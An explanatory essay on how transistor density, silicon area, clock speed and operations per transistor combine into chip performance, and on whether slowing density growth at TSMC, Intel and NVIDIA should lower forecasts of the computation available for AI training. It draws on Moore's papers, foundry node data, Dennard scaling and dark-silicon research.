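# Whether slower transistor-density growth should lower forecasts of computing performance

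## How transistor density is related to computing performance

Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimetre of a chip. For decades it grew exponentially, and computers became faster along with it. Density growth has since slowed, but the fastest chips have kept getting faster. Both facts matter to people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI), because one of the main things they try to predict is how much computation developers will be able to use to train a model.

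### Transistors, dies, cores and FLOP/s

A transistor is an electrical switch. A voltage on its gate turns a current on or off, and circuits of many transistors store data and do arithmetic. Chipmakers build transistors by the billion on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. They project ultraviolet light through a patterned mask onto the wafer, etch the pattern into the surface, and build up the circuit layer by layer. Then they cut the wafer into rectangles called dies. Customers buy a package, which may hold several dies and some memory.

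Lithography equipment can expose only a limited area at once, and this "reticle limit" caps the size of a die. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the standard hardware for training AI, often come close to the limit (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). NVIDIA, the dominant GPU maker, gets around it in its Rubin GPU by joining two maximum-size dies in one package, for a total of 336 billion transistors.

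A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Manufacturers name nodes in nanometres, such as 7 nm, but the names no longer match any physical dimension of the transistor. A smaller number indicates a newer process, but it is a poor guide to how much denser that process is.

A core is a unit that calculates in parallel with others on the same chip, but chipmakers count cores differently. NVIDIA's A100 GPU has 108 "streaming multiprocessors", each with 64 cores for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 4 tensor cores, which multiply matrices (NVIDIA, 2022). One could correctly say that the A100 has 108, 432 or 6,912 cores, depending on which of these units one counts. AMD and Intel use other names, and a single Intel "vector engine" does the work of a group of NVIDIA's small cores.

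Speed is easier to compare, and is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition, on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's peak performance is the FLOP/s it would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy on every tick of its clock. Each of the A100's 6,912 small cores can do one multiplication and one addition per tick, and the clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Its peak is therefore 6,912 × 2 × 1.41 billion = 19.5 trillion FLOP/s (19.5 teraFLOP/s), the figure NVIDIA lists for 32-bit numbers. Real programs run slower. *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin's essay on what the end of Moore's law would mean for AI, puts the best training runs at 30 to 75 per cent of peak.

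### What Moore predicted

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) is the article behind Moore's law. It examined how many components, meaning transistors and other parts such as resistors, a chip should have to make each component cheapest. Putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them. But a more complex chip is also more likely to be defective, and past some point the cost of discarded chips exceeds the savings. In 1965 the cheapest number per chip was about 50 components. Moore expected it to double every year, reaching about 1,000 by 1970 and 65,000 by 1975.

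Moore's forecast was about the number of components on a chip. He argued that existing methods could already achieve the density it required, by placing a transistor on every square two-thousandths of an inch wide. That is 250,000 per square inch, or about 390 per square millimetre, so 65,000 components would fill about a quarter of a square inch. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law, traces the forecast to a line through just five data points, from 1959 to 1964, and credits Carver Mead with the name "Moore's law".

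Ten years later the forecast had come roughly true, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the growth into its sources. Since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had raised density about 32-fold. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, leaving a factor of about 100 in the 65,000-fold total. Moore attributed the rest to "circuit and device cleverness", by which designers had given less of the surface to wiring and insulation and more to working components. He expected area and line width to go on improving as before, but thought cleverness was close to its limit and would add at most another factor of four. He therefore lowered his forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, the form of Moore's law that people now quote.

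### Count, density and cost

People use "Moore's law" for at least three quantities: transistors per chip, transistors per square millimetre, and cost per transistor. They can move apart.

NVIDIA's A100 has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, or 66 million per square millimetre. Its successor, the H100, has 80 billion on 814 square millimetres, or 98 million per square millimetre. Because the two dies are almost the same size, count and density both rose by about half. Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100, but on two dies. If each die has half the transistors, about 168 billion, and is about as large as the H100's, density has roughly doubled while the count per package has quadrupled. A maker can therefore keep the number of transistors per package growing at its earlier rate for a while by using more silicon, even if density grows more slowly.

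Leaving defects aside, the cost of a transistor is the cost of a square millimetre of finished chip divided by the number of transistors on it. If a new node doubles both the density and the cost of each square millimetre, transistors get smaller but not cheaper. Constantin, using estimates from the consultancy International Business Strategies, dates the end of falling transistor costs to the 28 nm node in 2011. On those estimates, Moore's law as he first defined it, in terms of the number of components per chip that minimises the cost of each, stopped holding long ago, even though the number on the most advanced chips kept rising.

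### Four factors that multiply to peak performance

Peak performance is the product of four quantities:

**peak performance = transistor density × silicon area × clock frequency × operations per transistor per clock cycle**

Density times area gives the number of transistors. Clock frequency is the number of ticks per second. The last factor is the number of arithmetic operations the chip completes per tick, divided by its number of transistors. The A100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 312 teraFLOP/s, which works out to about 221,000 operations per tick from 54.2 billion transistors, or roughly four operations per tick for every million transistors.

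This number is small because a multiplier takes many transistors, and much of a chip stores data, moves it or controls the other circuits. The number also depends heavily on the kind of arithmetic. With ordinary 32-bit operations on its small cores, the same A100 reaches 19.5 teraFLOP/s, one-sixteenth as much. Density, area and clock frequency are the same in both cases, so the 16-fold difference comes entirely from operations per transistor per cycle. Any statement about the growth of peak performance therefore has to specify the number format and the circuits it covers.

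The equation is true by definition, since the last factor is whatever remains after dividing by the other three. But the factors can affect one another. Designers may use extra transistors for memory instead of arithmetic, which raises density and lowers operations per transistor. Higher density can also limit clock speed because of heat, a problem that became acute when Dennard scaling (the rule that power per unit of area stays constant as transistors shrink) failed in the mid-2000s.

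### Adding growth rates

Peak performance is the product of density, area, clock frequency and operations per transistor per cycle, so the yearly change in its logarithm equals the sum of the yearly changes in their logarithms. Percentage growth rates compound rather than add. If two factors each grow 40% a year, their product grows 96% a year, because 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96.

The order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten, is a convenient logarithmic unit for growth. Something that doubles every *T* years grows by a factor of 2^(1/*T*) each year, or 0.301/*T* OOMs, where 0.301 is the base-ten logarithm of 2. Something that doubles every two years therefore grows by 41%, or 0.15 OOMs, a year and takes about 6.6 years to grow tenfold. The doubling time for a yearly growth rate *r* is ln 2 / ln(1 + *r*) years.

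A 65,000-fold increase over sixteen years is 0.30 OOM a year, of which the factor of 100 from cleverness contributed 0.125. The remaining growth of about 0.175 OOM a year is a doubling every 1.7 years, fairly close to the two years Moore chose in his 1975 revision.

The step from the A100 to the H100 shows the same addition on modern chips. The H100 figures are preliminary numbers from NVIDIA's announcement, so the clock and performance entries are approximate.

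| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | Ratio | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | 66 | 98 | 1.50 | 0.18 |
| Silicon area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| Clock frequency (GHz) | 1.41 | about 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.11 |
| Operations per million transistors per cycle | 4.1 | about 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.22 |
| **Peak 16-bit performance (teraFLOP/s)** | **312** | **1,000** | **3.2** | **0.51** |

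The first four entries in the last column add up to the fifth, apart from rounding. Density supplied about a third of the gain. NVIDIA's own breakdown has no entry for density. It multiplies four factors to get a gain of about six times: 22% more streaming multiprocessors, twice as much work per multiprocessor in each clock cycle, a clock about 1.3 times faster, and a further doubling achieved by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Both breakdowns are correct, but a reader could easily conclude from NVIDIA's that density contributed nothing, when the extra transistors helped make the additional and more capable multiprocessors possible.

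Measured growth also depends on which chips are included. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to 102 NVIDIA datacentre GPUs from 2007 to 2025 and found that peak 16-bit performance rose 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. The research institute Epoch AI estimates 36% a year, a doubling every 2.3 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the gap to Epoch AI covering a wider range of devices and treating tensor cores separately, whereas their own trend includes tensor cores as soon as they appear. A ten-year forecast would show roughly 125-fold growth at the higher rate and about 22-fold at the lower.

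### Why AI forecasters care

The computation used to train a model equals the number of chips, times the peak performance of each, times the fraction of that peak the run achieves, times the length of the run. The number of chips is the hardware budget divided by the price of a chip. Training computation therefore depends on money spent, price-performance (peak performance per dollar), and training time. Some forecasts, including Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines, add a factor for better algorithms, which get more out of each operation. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes Cotra's model in detail.

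Performance per dollar has grown more slowly than performance because chips have become more expensive. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, launch prices rose about 15% a year and 16-bit performance per dollar rose 41%, while performance alone rose 62%. Epoch AI earlier analyzed 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, a growth rate of 32% a year.

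Faster chips account for only part of the growth in training computation. Epoch AI finds that training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly through higher spending. For the largest models since 2018, it estimates that the FLOP/s of the hardware grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for a little over a quarter of that growth. They could become more important, because training runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic sense, and that on current trends the largest models will reach that length around 2027. After that, growth would have to come from more chips or better ones.

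### The question

Suppose density used to double every two years and now doubles every four. Its contribution to performance growth falls from 0.15 to 0.075 OOM a year. If area, clock frequency and operations per transistor per cycle grow as they did before, a ten-year forecast of peak performance should come down by 0.75 OOM, to between one-sixth and one-fifth of what the old trend implied. If those three factors together contribute an extra 0.075 OOM a year, the forecast should not change.

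Published views differ widely on how closely computing performance follows transistor density. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* explained almost all past progress by transistor size and the number of cores, and forecast a plateau beginning between 2027 and 2035. Constantin likewise names smaller transistors and more cores as the main drivers. By contrast, *Transformative AI and Compute* argues that Moore's law is of little use for understanding AI hardware, because changes in chip design can raise performance much faster than density grows.

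The disagreement is about how far density growth has fallen and whether the other three factors can make up the difference throughout the forecast period. If a forecaster measures performance growth over years when density growth was already slowing, the measured rate includes the slowdown, and also lowering the forecast for the slowdown counts it twice.

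## How much transistor-density growth has slowed

Transistor density kept growing at its earlier pace for roughly a decade after clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s. Intel, then the leading maker of processors, introduced a new process about every two years from 65 nm in 2005 to 14 nm in 2014, and each one roughly doubled density.

Intel planned its next process, 10 nm, for around 2016 but reached volume production only in 2019. It claimed 2.7 times the density of 14 nm, a larger increase than usual, but spread over five years that is a doubling every 3.5 years. Density growth at Intel therefore slowed after 2014 because the new process was late. Estimates of the growth rate depend heavily on the years they cover. Burg and Ausubel's doubling times for density on Intel chips, for example, range from 17 to 33 months.

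### Transistors per chip

Long data series usually count transistors per chip, not per square millimetre. The newest is a public database of GPUs and central processing units (CPUs) that MIT released on 17 November 2026. Koomey (2026) writes in *MIT processor database just released* that it grew out of CPU records he and Zachary Schmidt began compiling about five years earlier, drawing on older collections from Stanford and elsewhere. They later worked with Neil Thompson's group at MIT.

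*What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) presents an early result from a talk given that October. Its main graph plots the geometric mean of transistors per CPU for each year from 1975 to 2025, with one regression line fitted to the whole period and a second line that doubles every two years. Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing", but the text does not give the slope of the fitted line or the size of the gap between the two lines.

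A single line fitted through fifty years gives only an average growth rate. If it rises less steeply than the line for doubling every two years, CPUs have on average fallen short of Moore's law, but we cannot tell from the line when the shortfall began. An average over all CPUs also depends on the mix of products and falls if makers release more small, cheap chips. Small differences in the growth rate have a large effect over fifty years. A doubling time of 2.12 years instead of 2 makes the final count 2.7 times lower.

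The 2.12-year figure comes from The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated regression on Wikipedia's list of microprocessors from 1970 to 2026. The paper splits the list at the median year and finds a doubling time of 2.08 years in the earlier half and 2.44 years in the later half, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.16). This is only weak evidence that the doubling time stayed the same, because the later chips are scattered so widely around the trend that the test could easily miss a real slowdown. The year of release explains 88% of the variation in (log) transistor counts in the earlier half but only 35% in the later half, because the later chips include very different kinds of processor.

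Transistor counts can keep rising while density stalls, because makers can use more silicon. In *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019) collected data on 4,031 CPUs and GPUs released since 2000 and found that transistors per chip were still growing exponentially. They attributed the growth in GPUs to higher density and a steady increase in the size of the largest dies. They concluded that smaller transistors alone could not keep up with Moore's law, though they took the law to mean a doubling every 18 months, a stricter standard than the usual two years. They also counted several dies in one package as a single chip, so some of the growth in their counts reflects packaging.

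Sun and colleagues had no transistor counts or die sizes for Intel processors from 2014 on, because Intel stopped publishing them just when its density growth was slowing. They relied mainly on large new AMD chips when they judged that CPUs had stayed on the earlier trend.

### Node names and measured density

Foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design, publish a transistor-density gain for each new process. The largest foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes NVIDIA's leading GPUs. It calls its 7 nm process N7, its 5 nm process N5, and so on.

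WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 5-Nanometer Update* lists the distance from one transistor gate to the next on an N7 chip as 57 nm, and the spacing of the finest wires as 40 nm. No dimension that matters for the chip's density is 7 nm. If node names were real lengths, density would rise with the square of their ratio, so moving from 7 nm to 5 nm would nearly double it. In its own summary of the 5 nm process, TSMC claimed almost that much, a gain of about 1.84 times in logic density, meaning the density of the circuits that calculate and control.

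Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* checked the claim against electron-microscope images of Apple's A15 phone chip. It used a formula promoted by Mark Bohr of Intel, which averages the density of two common circuits, a NAND gate and a flip-flop (a circuit that stores one bit):

**logic density = 0.6 × (NAND transistors ÷ NAND area) + 0.4 × (flip-flop transistors ÷ flip-flop area)**

On the A15, gates are 51 nm apart and each row of circuits is 210 nm high. A NAND gate has 4 transistors and is three gate spacings wide, so its area is 3 × 51 × 210 = 32,130 square nanometres, or 124 million transistors per square millimetre. A flip-flop has 32 transistors and is 19 spacings wide, which gives 157 million. The weighted average of the two densities is 137.6 million. The same method gives 90.6 million for N7, so the real gain in density was a factor of 1.52.

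Smaller dimensions explain only part of the roughly 1.5-fold increase in density from N7 to N5. The gate spacing shrank from 57 to 51 nm and the row height from 240 to 210 nm, which together raise density 1.28 times. The remaining factor of 1.19 comes from a layout change that reduced the number of dummy gates needed between neighbouring circuits from two to one. This kind of saving is hard to repeat, like the "cleverness" that Moore thought was close to its limit in 1975.

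Finished chips support the lower figure. Apple's A14, the first chip made on N5, has 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 square millimetres, or 134 million per square millimetre. Analysts who had multiplied N7's density by TSMC's claimed increase expected about 171 million. TSMC based its claim on the area of a complete Arm processor core laid out on each process. Designers can make a core smaller by accepting a lower speed, so the ratio depends on which versions TSMC compares. Angstronomics acknowledges that this method captures improvements in wiring that the formula misses, but finds that the formula better predicts the density of real chips.

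The table lists TSMC's claims and one from Intel. The N7 figure comes from TSMC's *Excellent Power, Performance, and Area (PPA); Proven Process Maturity*, and the logic figure for N3E, the second version of 3 nm, comes from AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*. The whole-chip figures for N3E and N2 come from Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, and TrendForce's *TSMC Reveals N2 Nanosheet Details* (2024) also reports a 15% gain for N2. The figures for the later TSMC processes, whose names are in tenths of a nanometre, come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). The Intel figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 18A process technology*. TSMC's whole-chip figures assume a mix of 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue circuits.

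| Step | Volume production | Gain if names were lengths | Claimed gain, logic | Claimed gain, whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 16 nm to N7 | 2018 | 5.2× | 3× | – |
| N7 to N5 | 2020 | 2.0× | 1.84× (measured: 1.52×) | – |
| N5 to N3E | late 2023 | 2.8× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| N3E to N2 | late 2025 | 2.3× | – | 1.15× |
| N2P (a variant of N2) to A16 | 2027 (planned) | 1.6× | – | 1.07–1.10× |
| N2 to A14 | 2028 (planned) | 2.0× | 1.23× | 1.2× |
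| A14 to A13 | 2029 (planned) | 1.2× | 1.06× | – |
| Intel 3 to Intel 18A | late 2025 | 2.8× | 1.3× (type not specified) | – |

The small density gain at N2 doesn't necessarily mean a lasting slowdown, because N2 introduced a new kind of transistor, the nanosheet. Angstronomics points out that TSMC's previous change of transistor type, at 16 nm, also brought little extra density. The next steps after that change were large, and N7 had three times the density of 16 nm. But TSMC's current roadmap shows no similar recovery. TSMC expects A14, its second generation of nanosheets, to be only about 20% denser than N2, three years later.

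### On-chip memory

The whole-chip gains are smaller than the logic gains mainly because of SRAM (static random-access memory), the fast on-chip memory that keeps data close to the processor's arithmetic units.

WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that TSMC's densest memory cell, which stores one bit, had an area of 0.021 square micrometres on both its 5 nm process, N5, and a later 3 nm process, N3E. The cell on the first version of 3 nm was only 5% smaller. Intel's cells were still shrinking, but more slowly. A cell on its Intel 4 process took up 70 to 80% of its previous area, compared with 50 to 60% in earlier generations.

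A hypothetical chip in the same article has 10 billion transistors, 40% of them in SRAM. On TSMC's 16 nm process it would measure 255 square millimetres, with memory taking up 17.6% of the area. On N5 it would shrink to 56 square millimetres. On N3 it would shrink only to 44, because the memory would still take up 12.6 square millimetres, almost 30% of the chip. Overall density would rise by a factor of 1.27 from N5 to N3, close to TSMC's whole-chip figure. Designs with a lot of on-chip memory, including those of some AI hardware startups, would gain less.

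SRAM density has since improved a little. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) reports 38.1 megabits per square millimetre for both TSMC's N2 and Intel's 18A, an improvement of 12% for TSMC and as much as 23% for Intel. Sources differ on the area of N2's memory cell. IEEE Spectrum gives 0.021 square micrometres, the same as on N5 in 2020, while Tom's Hardware gives 0.0175. If the larger figure is right, the cell did not shrink, and the gain came from reducing the area of the circuits around the cells. Cells would then fill about 80% of a memory block, compared with about 70% on N3E, and shrinking those circuits further could raise density by at most another quarter. If the smaller figure is right, the cell shrank by 17% in five years, which is still far slower than logic.

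The split between logic and memory has mixed implications for computing performance. Arithmetic units are logic, so a designer who keeps the amount of memory fixed can still fit more of them on a chip with each new process. But more arithmetic units usually need more data nearby, and the memory to hold it takes up nearly as much silicon as before.

### Cost per transistor

If transistors stopped getting cheaper at 28 nm, as the consultancy International Business Strategies estimates, the cost of a wafer must have risen about as fast as transistor density in later processes. After 28 nm, foundries had to expose some layers two or more times to print the finest patterns, and each extra exposure adds cost. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength, later removed some of those steps but is itself expensive. AnandTech reports that even some of the extreme-ultraviolet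 layers on TSMC's first 3 nm process need two exposures.

Intel disputed the claim, telling investors in the years around its 14 nm process that its cost per transistor was still falling because density was rising faster than the cost per square millimetre. Both positions could be true, since the consultancy was estimating costs across the industry, including for foundry customers, while Intel was describing its own factories. But Intel showed its costs as an index, without dollar amounts, so outsiders could not check them. Its argument also assumed that large density increases would arrive on time, an assumption undermined by the 10 nm delay.

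The disagreement about 28 nm matters less for forecasts than the size of the density gains from current processes. N2 makes a whole chip only 15% denser, so a 15% rise in the cost of finished silicon per unit area would cancel the saving per transistor.

TSMC has begun to plan for customers who will pay higher prices. According to Tom's Hardware, it will offer phone makers a new process every year, with small improvements and low redesign costs, and AI chip makers a new process every two years, with larger performance gains and less concern for cost. AI chips could therefore keep getting denser without the added density improving their price-performance.

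### When density slowed, and by how much

The date of the slowdown depends on what one measures. Counts of transistors per CPU show no clear break in the trend. Density growth slowed after 2014 on Intel's processes, but it did not clearly slow at TSMC until after N7. TSMC claimed a threefold gain in logic density between 16 nm, which entered volume production in 2015, and N7, which followed in 2018. That is equivalent to doubling in under two years, though it somewhat overstates the trend because 16 nm was barely denser than the process before it.

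The best available evidence for GPUs comes from a few NVIDIA chips. If each of Rubin's two dies is as large as the H100's, Rubin has about 206 million transistors per square millimetre, 3.1 times the density of the A100. The table converts this gain and the foundry figures into growth rates, using calendar years.

| Measure | Period | Gain | Doubling time (years) | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
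| Two-year doubling, for comparison | – | – | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| Intel logic, 14 nm to 10 nm (claimed) | 2014–2019 | 2.7× | 3.5 | 0.09 |
| TSMC logic, N7 to N5 (measured) | 2018–2020 | 1.52× | 3.3 | 0.09 |
| NVIDIA GPUs, A100 to Rubin | 2020–2026 | 3.1× | 3.6 | 0.08 |
| TSMC whole chip, N5 to N2 (claimed) | 2020–2025 | 1.5× | 8.6 | 0.03 |
| TSMC whole chip, N2 to A14 (planned) | 2025–2028 | 1.2× | 11 | 0.03 |

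NVIDIA's chips have gained density much faster than TSMC's whole-chip figures imply. One reason is probably that GPUs differ from TSMC's assumed mix, which is half memory and analogue circuits. Another is that a process offers several sets of standard circuits. The densest set on N5 reaches 137.6 million transistors per square millimetre, but Angstronomics calculates only 92.3 million for the faster, larger set, which is close to the H100's average of 98 million. Engineers could therefore make the next chips denser by packing circuits more tightly, on top of the gain from the new process.

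GPUs may have little room left to gain density by packing transistors more tightly on a given process. Rubin, which TSMC makes on a 3 nm process, has an estimated 206 million transistors per square millimeter, close to the 215 million that Angstronomics calculates for the densest logic on N3E. The estimate relies on an assumed die size, so the gap could be somewhat larger. If GPUs can no longer gain much from tighter packing, their density will grow at about the rate of the underlying process. Over ten years, the rate from the A100 to Rubin would raise density about sevenfold, while the rates TSMC gives for whole chips would only about double it. Doubling every two years would raise it 32-fold.

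## Why clock speeds stopped rising and chips gained cores

In *AI, Native Supercomputing and the Revival of Moore's Law*, Lu (2017) reports that the clock speed of a typical processor rose from 6 MHz in 1982 to 3 GHz in 2005. That 500-fold increase is 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, not far below the 0.15 from density doubling every two years. After 2005, clock speeds barely rose, although transistors kept shrinking. To raise clock speeds without overheating the chips, engineers had to lower the voltage as transistors shrank, and they could not keep lowering it.

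### Dennard scaling step by step

Switching a transistor requires charging or discharging its gate and the attached wires. The time and energy this takes depend on the supply voltage and the capacitance, which is the charge needed per volt. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when engineers divide every dimension and voltage by the same factor *k*. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical value of *k* for one generation.

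| Quantity | Reason for the change | Change | If *k* = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | Length and width both fall by *k* | × *k*² | 1.96 |
| Electric field | Voltage and distance both fall by *k* | none | 1 |
| Capacitance | Gate area falls by *k*², insulator thickness by *k* | ÷ *k* | 0.71 |
| Switching delay | Capacitance × voltage ÷ current; each falls by *k* | ÷ *k* | 0.71 |
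| Clock frequency | Inverse of the delay | × *k* | 1.4 |
| Energy per switch | Capacitance × voltage² | ÷ *k*³ | 0.36 |
| Power per transistor | Energy per switch × clock frequency | ÷ *k*² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit area | Power per transistor × transistors per unit area | none | 1 |

The electric field stays the same, so the smaller transistor behaves like the larger one. Power per unit area also stays the same, so a chip with twice as many transistors, each switching 40% faster, gives off no more heat than its predecessor.

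If silicon area and operations per transistor per cycle stay the same, each generation's higher density multiplies peak performance by *k*² and its higher clock frequency multiplies it by *k*, for a total gain of about 2.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, a third of that gain comes from the clock. Once clock speeds levelled off, each doubling of density added a third less to performance on that scale.

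Real chips followed the rule only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 review by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, traces supply voltages back to the 1980s and shows that makers held them at 5 volts for four generations, until the mid-1990s, then lowered them roughly in proportion to transistor size. Makers also doubled clock frequency each generation instead of raising it by the rule's 40%, partly by dividing each instruction into shorter steps so less had to happen per tick. Power per unit area rose about 30-fold, so chips were already hard to cool by the time the voltage stopped falling.

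### Leakage and the stuck voltage

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold a small current still leaks through, and it grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. By Horowitz and colleagues' figures, leakage rises tenfold for about every 80 millivolts the threshold drops. If one generation of transistors divides a 300-millivolt threshold by 1.4, the threshold falls by 86 millivolts and leakage rises about twelvefold. Doing the same in the next generation would multiply leakage again. The rate of increase per millivolt depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor doesn't reduce it.

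Engineers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold. Because a transistor switches slowly when its supply voltage is close to its threshold, supply voltages also fell slowly or not at all from the 130 nm process on. Engineers deliberately accepted some leakage, since a higher threshold would require a higher supply voltage. Horowitz and colleagues report that a chip uses the least total power for a given speed when leakage power is about 30% of switching power.

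With the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls only by *k* instead of *k*³. If the clock speed also stays the same, power per transistor falls by *k* while the number of transistors per unit area rises by *k*², so power per unit area rises by *k*, or 40% a generation. If the clock speed also rose by 40%, power per unit area would nearly double. After two generations at a constant clock speed, a chip has about four times as many transistors but needs twice the power. It can run only half of them within its old power limit, and Lu estimates the same fraction for cores.

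*Modeling Performance of Data Collection Systems for High-Energy Physics* (Olin-Ammentorp, Wu and Chien, 2024) assumes in its projections that density will keep rising while the speed of each circuit element and total power stay about constant. By the formula above, voltage must then fall by about 15% per generation, unless capacitance falls faster than the transistors shrink.

Engineers anticipated the problem. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a forum comment on the history, points out that the 1974 paper noted that leakage below the threshold does not scale. The industry's 2001 roadmap also discussed leakage. It was much harder to predict which workarounds would succeed. For example, the insulator under the gate was becoming so thin that current passed through it. Work on replacement materials began in the mid-1990s, and Intel released chips that used them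 in 2007. That solved the insulator problem for a time, but nobody found a comparable fix for the threshold voltage.

Sun and colleagues found that GPU power per square millimetre stayed between 1.2 and 1.8 watts in most processes, and concluded that Dennard scaling had generally held until 7 nm. But makers who design up to a fixed cooling limit would also keep power density steady, whether or not voltage was falling. Sun and colleagues themselves credit power-saving techniques such as lowering the clock and voltage at times and cutting off the clock to idle circuits. They also found that GPU clocks tripled, from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz, and named this the most important cause of rising GPU performance. GPUs had room to catch up because they had started at a fifth of the clock speed of CPUs.

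### What cores can and cannot do

Before 2005, designers used many of their extra transistors to make a single core more elaborate. But by a rule of thumb called Pollack's rule, a core's performance grows with the square root of its area, so a core twice as large is only about 1.4 times as fast. Two cores of the original size can do twice as much work as one, if the work can be divided between them.

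Using more cores can also save power. Suppose two units running at half speed replace one running at full speed. Slower circuits can work at a lower voltage, and if the voltage falls by 20%, the pair uses 2 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.64 times as much power for the same output. Horowitz and colleagues note that the pair also needs some energy to distribute data and collect results, though usually a modest amount. In 2004 Intel cancelled its next single-core design and made multiple cores its main route to higher performance, the computer architect Hadi Esmaeilzadeh recalled in *Hadi Esmaeilzadeh on Dark Silicon* (2013), an interview by the AI research institute MIRI.

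Software had to change as well. A faster clock speeds up every program, but extra cores speed up only the parts that can run at the same time. If a fraction *f* of a program's running time can be divided among *N* equal cores, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *N*)**

Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on one core, and 95 of those minutes are work that can be divided among cores. On 8 cores the divisible part takes just under 12 minutes and the rest still takes 5, so the program finishes in about 17 minutes, 5.9 times faster. On 64 cores it takes 6.5 minutes. No number of cores can bring it below 5 minutes, so the speed-up cannot exceed 20-fold. The table applies the formula to four programs and includes a column for 6,912 cores, the number of small cores on an A100.

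| Share that can be divided | 8 cores | 64 cores | 6,912 cores | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.9× | 3.8× | 4.0× | 4× |
| 95% | 5.9× | 15× | 20× | 20× |
| 99% | 7.5× | 39× | 99× | 100× |
| 99.99% | 8.0× | 64× | 4,087× | 10,000× |

Thousands of cores are of little use unless almost all of the work can be divided among them. Neural networks come close to meeting this condition. Lu describes their computation as mostly matrix multiplication, which repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns produces 16.8 million entries, and a chip can calculate each entry without waiting for any other. A network's layers must run in order, but each layer contains a lot of work that can be divided, and developers can add more by processing many training examples together. Larger networks have larger matrices, so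 the share of their work that can be divided tends to be higher.

A GPU suits this work because its designers left out much of what makes a single CPU core fast. Prather (2024) explains in *KHARMA*, a paper on software for simulating black holes, that GPUs omit features such as branch prediction, which predicts a program's next step before it has been determined. Designers use the saved transistors for more arithmetic units.

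### The dark-silicon forecast

In 2011 many computer architects expected the number of cores to double with each generation, and performance to double with it. *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2011) tested this with a model covering five generations, from 45 nm to 8 nm. Five doublings would make chips 32 times faster, but the model gave an average speedup of 7.9 times on optimistic assumptions. The paper also forecast that at 8 nm more than half of the area set aside for cores would be "dark silicon", which has to stay switched off because there is not enough power to run it.

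The model had three parts. For transistors, the researchers used the industry's 2010 roadmap as the optimistic case and Shekhar Borkar's projections as the conservative one. For cores, they gathered data on 152 processors and used 20 Intel and AMD chips made at 45 nm to estimate the least power and area a core needs for a given speed. For whole chips, they extended Amdahl's law to account for on-chip memory, memory bandwidth and different arrangements of large and small cores. They then searched for the fastest design for each of 12 programs, keeping the cores within 125 watts and 111 square millimetres, the budget of a four-core Intel Nehalem chip at 45 nm. They measured every speed-up against that chip.

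The programs came from PARSEC, a standard collection of parallel software that includes video encoding and option pricing. Depending on the program, between 75% and 99.99% of the work could be divided among cores. The 7.9 figure is for chips with CPU-like cores. Chips with GPU-like cores reached only 2.7 times the speed of the Nehalem on the same programs. Under the conservative projections, the best design for each program averaged 3.7 times the Nehalem's speed.

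Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues describe a "nearly 24-fold gap" between their forecast of a 7.9-fold gain and the 32-fold gain from doubling every generation, but 24 is the difference between those figures. Their ratio is only about four. The yearly growth rate also depends on when 8 nm was due. The researchers took 2024 from the industry roadmap, which makes a 7.9-fold gain equal to 16% a year. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era*, the study's 2013 version, dated 8 nm to 2018, which makes the same gain equal to 23% a year.

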